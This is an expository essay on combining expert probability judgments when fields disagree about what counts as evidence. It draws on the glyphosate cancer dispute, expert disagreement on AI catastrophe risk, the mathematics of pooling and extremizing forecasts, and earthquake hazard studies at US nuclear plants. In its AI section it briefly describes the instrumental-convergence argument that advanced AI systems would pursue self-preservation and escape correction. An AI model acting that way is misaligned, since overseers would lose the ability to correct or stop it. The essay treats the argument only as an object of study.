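# Combining risk judgments from experts who disagree about what counts as evidence

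## Why experts from different fields read the same evidence differently

Governments, companies and insurers often have to make decisions about dangers that nobody can measure directly, and they usually begin by asking experts how likely the danger is. When the experts come from several fields, their answers can differ by a factor of ten or more. Combining these answers into a single number, distribution, ranking or statement is called aggregation, and statisticians, engineers and psychologists have been devising methods for it since the middle of the twentieth century. Many of these methods treat experts as imperfect instruments that all measure the same thing. This assumption is reasonable when experts disagree because one has seen less evidence than another or made a mistake. It fits badly when they have looked at the same material but learned different rules in their fields about what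 counts as evidence.

A field's evidence standard is the set of rules, written or not, for which evidence may change a judgment and by how much. Most fields don't write their standard down, so outsiders have to infer it from what practitioners do. Agencies that assess chemicals write down much of theirs, so a dispute between two of these agencies is an unusually good example of how evidence standards work in practice.

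### Two verdicts on glyphosate

Glyphosate, the active ingredient of Roundup, is the most widely used herbicide in the world. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, classed it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which reviews pesticides for the European Union, concluded after reading IARC's report that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer, and all but one of the member states' experts agreed.

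IARC and EFSA had admitted different studies. IARC (2015), citing transparency, accepts only publicly available data that are detailed enough for outside scientists to check. Its 17 experts could therefore use manufacturers' animal studies only where a regulator had already published an adequate summary. EU law requires manufacturers to submit full study reports, and EFSA read these alongside the published literature. According to *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity* (Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues, 2017), written by participants in the EU assessment, IARC's group had six industry studies, two in mice and four in rats, plus one published rat study that found no increase in tumours. The EU reviewers had all of these and five more.

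Nobody outside the agency can check a verdict that depends on confidential reports, but a reviewer who uses only the open literature misses most of the long-term animal studies of glyphosate. Rules about laboratory practice also affect which evidence counts. *Novel strategies and new tools to curtail the health effects of pesticides*, a commentary critical of regulators, notes that they relied mostly on industry tests for DNA damage that followed Good Laboratory Practice, a set of guidelines for consistent and reliable testing. About 1% of those tests were positive. IARC drew on a different body of work and rated the evidence for DNA damage as "strong".

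The choice of which studies to admit explains only part of the disagreement, because IARC and the EU experts used the same human studies. Several case-control studies, which compare the past exposures of people who have a disease with those of people who do not, linked glyphosate to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The only cohort study available, which followed more than 50,000 farmers and pesticide applicators in two American states, found no link. The EU experts gave the cohort study more weight. IARC gave it less because the follow-up had been too short for many cancers to appear. The cohort study contained 92 lymphoma cases, compared with 650 in a pooled analysis of American case-control studies. IARC's group also combined all the studies, including the cohort study, and found a statistically significant association.

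IARC called this human evidence "limited", meaning that a causal reading is credible but nobody can confidently rule out chance, bias or confounding. The EU rules define "limited" the same way, but most of the EU experts judged the evidence "very limited" and too weak to justify a classification.

IARC's experts and the EU reviewers also read the mouse studies differently. IARC's group looked for trends, meaning tumours that become more common as the dose rises, and found significant ones in two studies, in tumour types that untreated animals rarely develop. The EU reviewers knew of the trends but weighed them against the lack of a significant difference between any single dose group and its controls, the failure of the tumours to recur consistently in similar studies, and signs that the highest doses had made the animals generally ill. Trend tests are better at detecting an effect on a rare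 tumour, while checks for consistency protect against the chance findings that are bound to turn up when many studies each count many kinds of tumour. A competent toxicologist could defend either emphasis, but the choice could change the classification. Kathryn Guyton, a senior toxicologist at IARC, explained in Scientific American's *Widely Used Herbicide Linked to Cancer* that "sufficient" evidence in animals together with "limited" evidence in humans puts a substance in the "probably carcinogenic" group. If IARC's experts had read the mouse studies as the EU reviewers did, the same rule would ordinarily have led to a lower class.

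EFSA and IARC also framed the question differently, though by less than people often suppose. EFSA's *Glyphosate* (2015), a fact sheet for the public, attributes the disagreement mainly to EFSA judging the pure substance while IARC judged it together with the commercial products that contain it, whose other ingredients may do the damage. This cannot fully explain the disagreement, because IARC rated the animal evidence "sufficient" on studies of pure glyphosate alone. The two bodies also disagreed about hazard, meaning whether glyphosate can cause cancer at all. IARC's class is a hazard finding, which expresses the strength of the evidence rather than anyone's probability of falling ill, and EFSA's *Glyphosate* press release also put its verdict in terms of hazard. Their disagreement on this question therefore cannot be explained by the common claim that IARC judges hazard while regulators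 judge risk (whether a substance will cause cancer at the doses people meet).

Neither system is simply more cautious than the other. Tarazona and colleagues compared 53 pesticides that both systems had assessed. The classifications were equivalent for 29, and the EU's was stricter for 14.

### The standards that meet in arguments about AI

Nobody has written comparable rules for judging whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, so the people who make that judgment rely on the habits of their own fields.

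Economists put most trust in identified causal effects, which are measured with a design that separates cause from coincidence, such as a randomised trial or a law that changed in one region but not its neighbour. When a question is too big to study this way, they turn to long records of growth, wages and employment. An economist who hears that AI will transform the economy within a decade is likely to ask why it should break trends that electricity and the computer did not.

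Machine-learning researchers use benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems, and experiments that other people can rerun. This standard of evidence is demanding and has served the field well, but it is easiest to apply to systems that exist. When a claim is about a system that nobody has built yet, researchers can at best experiment on a similar but weaker one.

Forecasters start from base rates. They choose a class of similar past events, count how often the outcome occurred, and adjust for what is special about the case. They also trust a person with a history of accurate forecasts over one with a better title. Human extinction has no base rate in the ordinary sense, so the estimate depends mostly on which class the forecaster chooses. A forecaster who chooses "new technologies that people feared" would start with a probability close to zero, while one who chooses "species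 that met a more capable competitor" would start much higher.

Much AI safety research rests on theoretical arguments with several steps. One well-known component is instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, because these help with almost any goal. A fuller argument also includes the claims that developers will build systems more capable than people, that training will not reliably give those systems the intended goals, and that people will fail to correct them in time. Researchers can apply this kind of theory to an event without precedent, for which the other standards of evidence are of limited use.

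*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), which catalogues sceptical positions in order to rebut them, quotes the common objection that doomsday scenarios need "a long sequence of if-then contingencies", any one of which could fail. The objection has some force because probabilities shrink when multiplied. If each of five steps has a 90% probability given the steps before it, the whole sequence has a probability of 59%; at 50% each, it is 3%. Two people who differ moderately about each step will therefore differ widely about the whole sequence. Defenders can reply that several chains may lead to the same disaster, so the product for one chain understates the total probability. Both points are sound, but neither helps to estimate the probability of a step that no one has observed.

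The same work disputes who should count as an expert, arguing that skill in building AI does not make someone an expert in its safety. A standard of evidence therefore determines whose testimony to admit as well as which studies.

Experts within each field also differ in the standards they use. Some economists build theoretical models in which growth accelerates without limit, and many safety researchers mainly run experiments on current models. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award in computing for the same line of research. Hinton and Bengio warn that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation, but LeCun puts the probability at effectively zero.

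*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with machine-learning training, who rated their agreement with a set of statements from 1 to 5. For the statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. The standard deviation over all respondents was 1.19, so academics could still have disagreed considerably among themselves. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard the term "instrumental convergence" or had only heard it. Safety researchers, in turn, knew somewhat less than the others about the harder machine-learning concepts.

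The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with safety concepts, and Field concludes that the safety field should explain its concepts better. That may be right, but it is just as possible that people trained to give theoretical arguments little weight see no reason to read them, in which case clearer explanations would change few minds. The survey results fit both explanations. The sample is also small, especially for the most important group. Only one in ten of those invited replied, and about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship programme.

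In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to break down statements about AI by guests of the Lex Fridman podcast into chains of premises, and labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value. They then paired optimists about existential risk with pessimists and looked for the premises on which each pair disagreed. Current facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the root disagreements, meaning those that did not follow from another disagreement. Causal claims made up 40% of the root disagreements and forecasts 26%, both well above their share of the premises. Values made up 11%. So the two sides mostly accept the same description of the present but disagree about what it implies.

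Koçak and colleagues' scheme has no label for disputes about evidence standards, so these disputes appear under other headings. LeCun argued on the podcast that every technological breakthrough in history has led to countermeasures. In a separate episode, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, argued in effect that history is no guide to a risk that allows no second chance. Koçak and colleagues paired the two arguments and classified the disagreement as one about facts. But both men could agree on every historical fact and still disagree about whether history counts as evidence here.

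### Four sources of disagreement

Two experts may give different probabilities because they started from different priors, the probabilities they held before looking at the evidence. They may also count different things as evidence, give the same evidence different weights, or be answering different questions without noticing. An outside observer would find it hard to tell which of these explanations applies, as the following invented example shows.

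Suppose that Ana and Ben are judging whether some technology will cause a disaster, and that both start at 1%. Two pieces of evidence arrive, a theoretical argument and a laboratory demonstration. The strength of each is its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence would be if the disaster were coming than if it were not. Let the ratio be 10 for the argument and 3 for the demonstration. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply in odds, where the probability of an event is divided by the probability of its absence:

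odds after the evidence = odds before × first ratio × second ratio

A probability of 1% corresponds to odds of 1 to 99. Ana admits both pieces of evidence, so her odds become 30 to 99, a probability of 30/129, or about 23%. Ben works in a field that does not let untested arguments move a number. He admits only the demonstration, and his odds become 3 to 99, a probability of about 3%. (Multiplying the ratios assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent once one knows whether the disaster is coming. If the demonstration merely acts out a step of the argument, Ana has counted that step twice.)

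Neither has miscalculated, and Ben need not think the argument is wrong. But anyone who sees only his answer cannot tell that the disagreement is about what counts as evidence, because he could have reached the same figure in other ways.

| Where Ben differs from Ana | How he gets his figure | Ben's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Admissible evidence | Starts at 1%, uses only the demonstration (ratio 3) | 2.9% |
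| Prior | Starts at 0.1%, accepts both ratios (10 and 3) | 2.9% |
| Weight | Starts at 1%, admits both but gives them ratios of 2 and 1.5 | 2.9% |
| Reading of the question | Agrees on 23% for "ever", but takes the question to mean "by 2050" and expects an eighth of the risk by then | 2.9% |

These explanations differ in what would change Ben's mind. If he has misread the question, clearer wording can quickly resolve the disagreement. If he gives the argument little weight, Ana can ask which step he finds weak and try to repair it. If his prior is low, they need to discuss what sort of event this is and how often similar events have happened. If he excludes theoretical arguments altogether, improving the argument won't help, and Ana would do better to look for an experiment that tests one of its steps. Excluding evidence is mathematically the same as giving it a likelihood ratio of 1, which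 is why the two are easily confused.

Real disputes mix these sources. In the glyphosate case, the two bodies admitted different studies, weighted the shared ones differently and asked somewhat different questions. Priors may also have played a part, since earlier regulatory reviews had all found glyphosate to be of low toxicity to mammals, but neither body states a prior, so nobody can check. These sources are even harder to separate among AI researchers, whose rules of evidence are unwritten. Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk analyst, has pointed to science's conservative norms about accepting new claims. Such a norm could affect a person's prior, the evidence they admit or the weight they give it.

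### A test for methods of aggregation

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view of the main question. For Ana and Ben, the crux is whether an untested argument can justify changing a probability. An aggregate exposes a crux if readers can see it in the result, and hides it otherwise. It resolves the crux if the experts' views on it converge for stated reasons. The reasons need to be stated because people in a group also converge out of fatigue or deference, and the final numbers look the same.

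The plain average of Ana's and Ben's answers is 13% whichever row of the table is true, so it doesn't show that they disagree, or why. Publishing both answers shows the gap but not the reason for it. Publishing their priors and ratios shows the reason. To resolve the disagreement, Ben would have to accept a reason for giving the argument some weight, or Ana would have to accept a reason for giving it none.

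Structured elicitation is a fixed procedure for collecting and combining experts' probabilities or ratings. For instance, experts might answer privately, discuss their answers, and then answer again. The procedure can show why they disagree only if it records their reasons. A conditional forecast is a probability given on the assumption that some other event happens. Ben might say 3% today but 20% if a laboratory reproduced the argument's central step, and we would learn more about his standard of evidence from the second number than from the first. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated person gives many events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them occur. Calibration offers a way to choose between experts without settling their argument, but only on questions whose outcomes are known soon enough. That limit is serious for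 AI. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a far higher probability of extinction from AI than superforecasters did. Superforecasters are generalists who were highly accurate in earlier tournaments, but there is no record of accuracy on extinctions that could be used to choose between the two groups.

By this test, the two glyphosate reviews of 2015 did reasonably well at exposing the disagreement. Each body published a verdict with reasons, and a patient reader can find most of the points on which they differ. They did less to resolve it. In 2023 EFSA produced a renewal report of about 11,000 pages, more than twice the usual length, and the EU renewed its approval of glyphosate for ten years. In 2025 the Ramazzini Institute, an Italian research centre, published a study in which rats that were exposed to glyphosate in the womb and then drank it for two years developed more malignant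 tumours, even at doses that EU agencies consider safe. Henderson reports in *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data* that the risk committee of the European Chemicals Agency decided on 8 September 2026 that the study changed nothing, and promised an explanation within a few months. Until the committee explains its decision, outsiders cannot tell whether it excluded the study, discounted it or found it outweighed by other evidence.

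Two months later, scientists at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences released a draft review of the human studies. *New Research Bolsters Evidence That Glyphosate Herbicide Can Cause Cancer* (Gillam, 2026) reported that the review found a "positive association" between glyphosate and cancers of the blood and lymphatic system. In *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer*, the blogger Health Nerd (2026) went through the same documents and saw no new data and little support for a link.

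## The arithmetic of pooling probabilities, and what it discards

The plain average that turned Ana's 23% and Ben's 3% into 13% is one of many formulas for combining probabilities. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviews these formulas and considers two main purposes for them, forming a consensus within a group and helping an outsider use expert opinions. The purpose matters because no formula has every property that people want. One that suits a committee seeking a compromise may mislead a minister who wants the best estimate.

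### Three rules and a 5% threshold

The linear pool is a weighted arithmetic average. If the experts give probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and their weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1, then

linear pool = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Analysts often use equal weights, though some set the weights by testing each expert's accuracy. The geometric pool averages odds instead, and does so by multiplying. Each probability p first becomes odds o = p/(1 − p), and then

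pooled odds = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ

geometric pool = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

For two experts with equal weights, the pooled odds are the square root of the product of their odds. Many forecasters call this "averaging log odds". The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, or the midpoint of the middle two if there is an even number of answers.

When experts roughly agree, the choice of rule hardly matters. Answers of 30% and 50% give 40% by the linear pool and 39.6% by the geometric pool. The results differ much more when one answer is very small. In a 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI catastrophe (a project in which opponents agree in advance on what evidence would shift each of their views), the typical answer was 20% in the worried camp and 0.12% among the sceptics. With equal weights, the linear pool is 10.06%. The geometric pool multiplies the odds, 0.25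 and about 0.0012, and takes the square root of the product, 0.0003. This gives odds of 0.0173, or a probability of 1.7%.

Suppose a government acts on any danger with a probability above 5%. It will act if its analysts use the linear pool but not if they use the geometric pool, even though the experts gave the same answers in both cases.

The two rules are sensitive to different changes in the answers. If the sceptics had answered 0.012%, a tenth of their actual figure, the linear pool would have stayed at 10% and the geometric pool would have dropped to 0.5%. If the worried camp had answered 40%, the linear pool would have doubled to 20%, while the geometric pool would have risen only to 2.8%. The linear pool therefore depends mostly on the highest answer, and it barely changes whether a sceptic answers one in a thousand or one in a million.

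*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, defends this behaviour on the grounds that expected losses are proportional to probabilities and that the expert with the higher figure may already have taken the other's reasons into account. An unreliable source can also shift an average of log odds by any amount, because log odds have no upper or lower limit. One commenter replied with a lottery in which nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10. The average is about 1 in 100, which would lead anyone who trusted it to buy many tickets. Another commenter used the same numbers for the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine people judge from the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth has looked it up, found it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus, and says 1 in 10. Here the average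 is far more sensible than the majority's answer. Because the ten numbers are the same in both cases, only the experts' reasons can distinguish them, and every pooling formula discards those reasons.

Commenters on the essay also pointed to the forecasting site Metaculus, where the median and the average of log odds have consistently beaten the average of probabilities on yes-or-no questions. This is good evidence about questions that resolve within a few years, but much weaker evidence about a question where nobody can score the forecasts and the experts disagree about what counts as evidence.

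### The median and the guest list

A few extreme answers have little effect on the median, because it ignores how far away they are. The median works poorly when opinions form two clusters, because it then falls inside the larger one. The table shows the results for a panel of 20 in which all members have equal weight and give the typical answer of their camp.

| Worried members | Sceptics | Linear pool | Geometric pool | Median |
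|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 15.0% | 6.2% | 20% |
| 11 | 9 | 11.1% | 2.2% | 20% |
| 10 | 10 | 10.1% | 1.7% | 10.1% |
| 9 | 11 | 9.1% | 1.3% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 15 | 5.1% | 0.45% | 0.12% |

An organiser who replaces two worried members with two sceptics can move the median from 20% to 0.12%, a factor of more than 160. In a real panel the answers would be more spread out and the median would move less abruptly, but it would still depend on who was invited. The two pools depend on this too, but they change more smoothly. Choosing whom to invite is itself a judgment about evidence, because someone who thinks that theoretical arguments about AI are worth hearing will invite the people who make them. Giving a separate median for each camp avoids the problem but doesn't produce a single number.

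### Agreement for opposite reasons

Pooling can also hide a disagreement between people whose final answers are identical. Suppose a particular disaster can happen only if some future AI capability arrives. Expert A gives a 90% probability that the capability will arrive and a 1% probability of disaster if it does. Expert B puts the same two probabilities at 2% and 45%. Each multiplies the two figures and reports a 0.9% probability of disaster.

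The two experts differ by a factor of 45 on both premises, but their conclusions don't show this because both are 0.9%. The linear pool, the geometric pool and the median are therefore also 0.9%. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, also discuss reporting a range of probabilities instead of a single one. A range would show the gap between 20% and 0.12%, but in this case it would be a single point.

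Averaging the experts' probabilities for each premise before multiplying gives 46% for the capability and 23% for disaster if it arrives. The product is 10.6%, almost twelve times the figure both experts agree on.

The yes-or-no version of this problem is the discursive dilemma. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, which requires both a valid contract and a breach of it. One judge accepts both premises, one accepts only the contract, and one accepts only the breach. The court will find the defendant liable if it votes on each premise, because each has two votes out of three, but not if it votes on the verdict, because only one judge thinks the defendant liable. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure, majority voting or otherwise, can guarantee consistent collective judgments if it treats all members alike and all propositions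 alike.

*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) notes that the conditions that lead to linear averaging for probabilities typically lead to dictatorship for yes-or-no judgments, meaning that one person's opinion always prevails. An analyst can apply the linear pool to A's and B's probabilities for all three outcomes: no capability, a harmless capability, and a capability followed by disaster. The result is consistent, but it implies a strange estimate of how dangerous the capability would be.

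| | Capability arrives | Disaster if it does | Disaster overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Expert B | 2% | 45% | 0.9% |
| Linear pool of the premises | 46% | 23% | 10.6% |
| Linear pool of the three outcomes | 46% | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Geometric pool of the premises | 30% | 8.3% | 2.5% |
| Geometric pool of the three outcomes | 26% | 8.3% | 2.1% |

An analyst can pool experts' opinions on the premises or on the conclusions. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized Part two*, make the case for starting with the premises. Some events are basic and others derive from them, so it can make sense to pool opinions on the basic events and let the results constrain the rest. This also allows different weights for different premises, which is useful when A knows more about computing and B knows more about disasters. But the result then depends heavily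 on the weights. Relying on A for the capability and on B for the danger gives a probability of 40.5%, and the reverse gives 0.02%.

The 10.6% is open to a serious objection because about 96% of it comes from combining A's confidence that the capability will arrive with B's high estimate of the harm it would cause, and neither expert holds both views. The two may even mean different things by "the capability". If A has in mind a modest system that is easy to build and fairly harmless, and B has in mind a far more powerful one, both could be right, and multiplying A's first answer by B's second would not describe any system. An analyst should settle which system each expert means before pooling anything. If they do mean the same one, their agreement on 0.9% is a coincidence and deserves little trust.

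Surveys can at least collect the premises behind a forecast. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) observe in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that forecasts of these effects unavoidably combine a view of what AI will be able to do with a view of how it will spread through the economy. They therefore asked respondents for the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and separately for economic forecasts under each.

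### What each rule preserves

The table also shows why theorists disagree about which pool is better. Suppose the capability arrives and everyone knows it. A now puts the probability of disaster at 1% and B at 45%, so the linear pool of these opinions is 23%. If the analyst had pooled their opinions beforehand and then updated the result, the answer would be 2.0%. A rule is externally Bayesian if the order makes no difference. The geometric pool passes this test, giving 8.3% either way, and the linear pool fails it unless one expert has all the weight. The median passes on a single yes-or-no question with an odd number of experts, because shared evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor and leaves the same person in the middle. Dietrich and List worry that, under a rule that fails, someone could manipulate the group's opinion by choosing when to disclose a piece of evidence.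 Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, worked out every formula that passes. The geometric pool is the best known but not the only one, and Dietrich and List find the extra conditions that single it out technical and not very compelling.

Elkin and Pettigrew think the linear pool's failure is less damaging than it looks. When an analyst updates a linear pool, each expert's weight changes in proportion to the probability the expert had given to what happened. A expected the capability and B did not, so A's weight rises from 50% to 98%. Their example is a horse race, in which it seems fair to trust the person who better predicted yesterday's result. The argument is weaker for A and B, because someone who underestimated the pace of AI research could still be right about the danger of what it produces. B loses almost all influence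 over the estimate of danger because of a mistake about the pace.

One advantage of the linear pool is marginalization, which means that the pooled probability of an event stays the same whichever other events are on the list. The geometric pool lacks this property. It gives disaster a probability of 0.9%, as both experts do, when the only question is whether disaster will happen, but 2.1% when it is applied to the three outcomes. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a simpler case, with three experts and three outcomes of which exactly one must occur. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. The geometric pool of each outcome taken alone is 32.5%, and the three add up to 97.5%. They can be rescaled to a third each, but then the first outcome's probability has risen only because someone asked about the other two. The medians are worse, at 25% each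 and 75% in total.

When there are more than two possible outcomes, linear pools are the only rules that both preserve unanimous opinions and make each event's pooled probability depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event. Dietrich and List credit this theorem to Aczél and Wagner and to McConway. A linear pool is externally Bayesian only if it is a dictatorship, so no rule except a dictatorship has all three properties.

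Neither pool reliably preserves independence. Suppose two experts both regard two hazards as unrelated. One gives each hazard a 50% probability, and therefore 25% to both happening. The other gives 10% to each and 1% to both. An equally weighted linear pool gives 30% to each hazard and 13% to both, although two unrelated hazards at 30% would coincide only 9% of the time. Elkin and Pettigrew take this seriously, because a group that violates independence can accept a set of bets on which it is certain to lose. Dietrich and List are less concerned, because they see little reason for a rule to preserve independence that is accidental rather than causal. The link between the hazards can also make sense, because if one of them happens, the pessimist was probably the better judge. Still, an analyst who pools each step of a long argument and then multiplies will get a different answer from one who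 pools the experts' own products, even if every expert regards the steps as independent.

### Calibration and extremizing

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of two or more distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated, unless one of them has all the weight.

An extreme case shows why. One forecaster hasn't seen the results of a series of fair coin tosses and always gives heads a 50% probability. Another has seen them and always says 0% or 100%. Both are perfectly calibrated. Their average is always 25% or 75%, yet whenever it is 75% the coin has landed heads. The average is underconfident because it gives weight to the forecaster who hasn't seen the results. Ranjan and Gneiting correct this by passing the linear pool through a curve that recalibrates it. Fitting the curve requires past forecasts with known outcomes.

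A simpler correction, extremizing, pushes the pooled probability away from 50%:

extremized odds = (pooled odds)^a, with a greater than 1

If the exponent a is 2, a pooled probability of 70% becomes 84% and one of 30% becomes 16%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* gives two reasons why this can help. The first is that random errors near either end of the scale can go only one way, so they pull an average towards 50%. This affects the arithmetic mean but not the median and arguably not the mean of the log odds. The second reason applies to all three. Forecasters who know that they have seen only part of the evidence sensibly stay closer to 50%, but the group has seen more than any member. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested an aggregator with one adjustable parameter on forecasts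 of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts, and it beat several widely used formulas. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* raises the worry that choosing the exponent gives the analyst an extra degree of freedom. An exponent that worked on geopolitical questions may not suit other questions.

*Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* points out that extremizing should move a forecast away from the prior probability, which need not be 50%. Suppose two people have independent evidence and both arrive at 25%. If they started from 50%, each has found evidence of 3 to 1 against the event, and their combined forecast should be 10%. If they started from 10%, each has found evidence of 3 to 1 in favour, and their combined forecast should be 50%. An analyst who knows only that both answered 25% cannot tell whether the combined forecast should be higher or lower than that.

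Extremizing gives an absurd result for the AI figures. With an exponent of 2, the geometric pool of 20% and 0.12% falls from 1.7% to 0.03%, a quarter of the sceptics' figure. That would be correct if both camps had started at 50% and then found independent evidence against catastrophe, but nobody interprets the worried camp's 20% as a reason for reassurance.

Dietrich and List distinguish people who interpret the same information differently from people who each have private information. The geometric pool suits shared information. For private information, they recommend multiplying the experts' probabilities, with a correction for the prior, because the group then knows more than any one member. Extremizing roughly approximates this. People who have read the same papers and disagree about what counts as evidence have little private information to combine, so the main reason for extremizing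 does not apply to them.

### Pooling across evidence standards

Even the case for the geometric pool assumes more agreement than experts have when they disagree about what counts as evidence. Genest derives the pool in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* for groups whose members share a likelihood for the data, meaning they agree on how strongly the data support each hypothesis. Dietrich and List make the same assumption, allowing members different priors but not different views of the evidential value of new information. In *Support for Geometric Pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart identify conditions, including a common prior, under which the geometric pool matches full Bayesian updating on the experts' opinions. They call these conditions restrictive.

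Ana and Ben share a prior of 1%, but Ana gives the theoretical argument a likelihood ratio of 10, while Ben in effect gives it a ratio of 1. The geometric pool of their answers is 8.7%, the same figure someone would reach by starting at 1%, accepting the demonstration and giving the argument a ratio of 3.2. The linear pool of 13% corresponds to a ratio of about 5. Neither Ana nor Ben has offered a reason for 3.2 or 5, and these values come entirely from the choice of formula.

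The objection is stronger when a field excludes evidence for reasons other than weakness. IARC, for instance, can exclude confidential studies without judging them uninformative. Entering its exclusion as a likelihood ratio of 1 and averaging that with EFSA's ratio would treat a rule about transparency as an opinion about toxicology. The average would also give the confidential studies partial weight, so the verdict would still depend on evidence that the public cannot check.

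The best defence of averaging starts from the position of a decision-maker who does not know whose standard is right. If one of the two must be, the laws of probability give

P(disaster) = P(Ana's standard is right) × 23% + P(Ben's standard is right) × 3%

This is a linear pool, with the decision-maker's confidence in each standard as its weights. *Average probabilities, not log odds* similarly argues that averaging the probabilities is correct if one expert is well calibrated and has used all the available information, the others add nothing, and nobody can tell which expert is the good one. Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, give a different Bayesian justification. If a decision-maker has specified only what answers to expect from the experts on average, and wants a formula that meets a certain consistency condition, the formula should be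 a weighted sum of the experts' probabilities and the decision-maker's own. Evans and Guo (2022), in *Combining Evidence*, prefer the linear pool because, unlike other rules, it preserves a consensus about the evidence, though Ana and Ben have no such consensus.

The defence works only if a standard of evidence can be right or wrong. Ben's can, at least in principle. His refusal to count theoretical arguments like Ana's would be a mistake if such arguments usually turned out to be correct, and a decision-maker can reasonably put a probability on that. But a rule adopted for transparency is not a prediction, so it has no probability of being correct. Averaging can still be defended as fair. Dietrich and List conclude that the linear pool is justified procedurally, as a way of representing everyone's opinions, but not epistemically. A committee may therefore adopt it as a compromise, provided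 it does not present the result as its best estimate of the danger.

Equal weights are not neutral either, because they assume each standard of evidence has a 50% chance of being right. With answers of 20% and 0.12%, the linear pool exceeds the 5% threshold once the worried camp's weight passes about 25%, while the geometric pool exceeds it only above 71%. Between those weights, the choice of formula determines whether the government acts. An analyst who publishes these break-even weights next to the two original answers lets readers debate whether the worried camp's kind of evidence deserves at least a quarter of the weight.

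## Earthquake hazard at nuclear plants: representing a whole community's views

The linear pool's sensitivity to its highest answer became a practical problem for American regulators in the 1980s. A large earthquake had hit Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886. In 1982 the US Geological Survey advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, to assess how likely such earthquakes were elsewhere along the eastern seaboard. The NRC paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a government research centre, to estimate the hazard at all 69 plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains. It also recommended that the power industry do its own study, so a group of utilities funded the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the industry's research body, to assess 56 of those sites.

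Both teams used probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, which estimates how likely the ground at a site is to shake harder than a given level in any one year. The analyst divides the region into source zones and estimates how often earthquakes of each size occur in each zone. A ground-motion model then predicts the shaking at the site from an earthquake's magnitude and distance. One sum combines these parts:

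yearly rate of shaking above a level = sum over all zones of (earthquakes per year in the zone × share of them that shake the site above that level)

A panel of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, noted that the two studies ranked the sites in much the same order. But Livermore's mean probabilities were consistently higher, in some cases by orders of magnitude. The medians were much closer. In 1987 Livermore traced the gap to three causes: the teams had set different minimum sizes for the earthquakes they counted, they used different ground-motion models, and only Livermore had corrected for local site conditions. The panel pointed out that these causes explained why the results differed, but not why competent analysts with similar data had chosen such different inputs.

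### How one expert could dominate the mean

Sobel's 1994 report for the NRC, *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites*, describes the method Livermore had used. Eleven experts judged where and how often earthquakes occur, and five judged ground motion. Livermore calculated the hazard for all 55 pairings of experts from the two groups, so each ground-motion expert influenced a fifth of the calculations. EPRI relied on six teams for the earthquake sources, but its own analysts chose and weighted three ground-motion models.

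One of Livermore's five experts, called expert 5 in the documents, supplied models that led to much higher estimates. One such expert can dominate a mean. Suppose, as an invented example, that four experts' models each imply a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that shaking will exceed some level, and the fifth expert's model implies 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean with equal weights is about 1 in 4,800, which is 21 times as high, and the fifth expert accounts for 96% of it.

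The real expert 5 seems to have had a smaller effect. The US Department of Energy (DOE) needed earthquake estimates for its own nuclear sites. A reviewer of its draft standard, whose comment appears in DOE (1992), objected that including expert 5 raised the peak ground acceleration by about 25–40%. On the rough assumption that the yearly probability falls with the square of the acceleration, this would multiply the probability by 1.6 to 2. The reviewer wanted expert 5 left out, so had no reason to understate the effect. When DOE compared both studies' ground-motion models with data from recorded earthquakes in the eastern United States, several models fitted, so the data could not show which was best.

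Expert 5 was therefore only part of the explanation. A larger part came to light in 1992 and 1993, when Livermore questioned its experts again. Seismologists describe how often earthquakes occur with the Gutenberg–Richter relationship:

log₁₀ N = a − b × m

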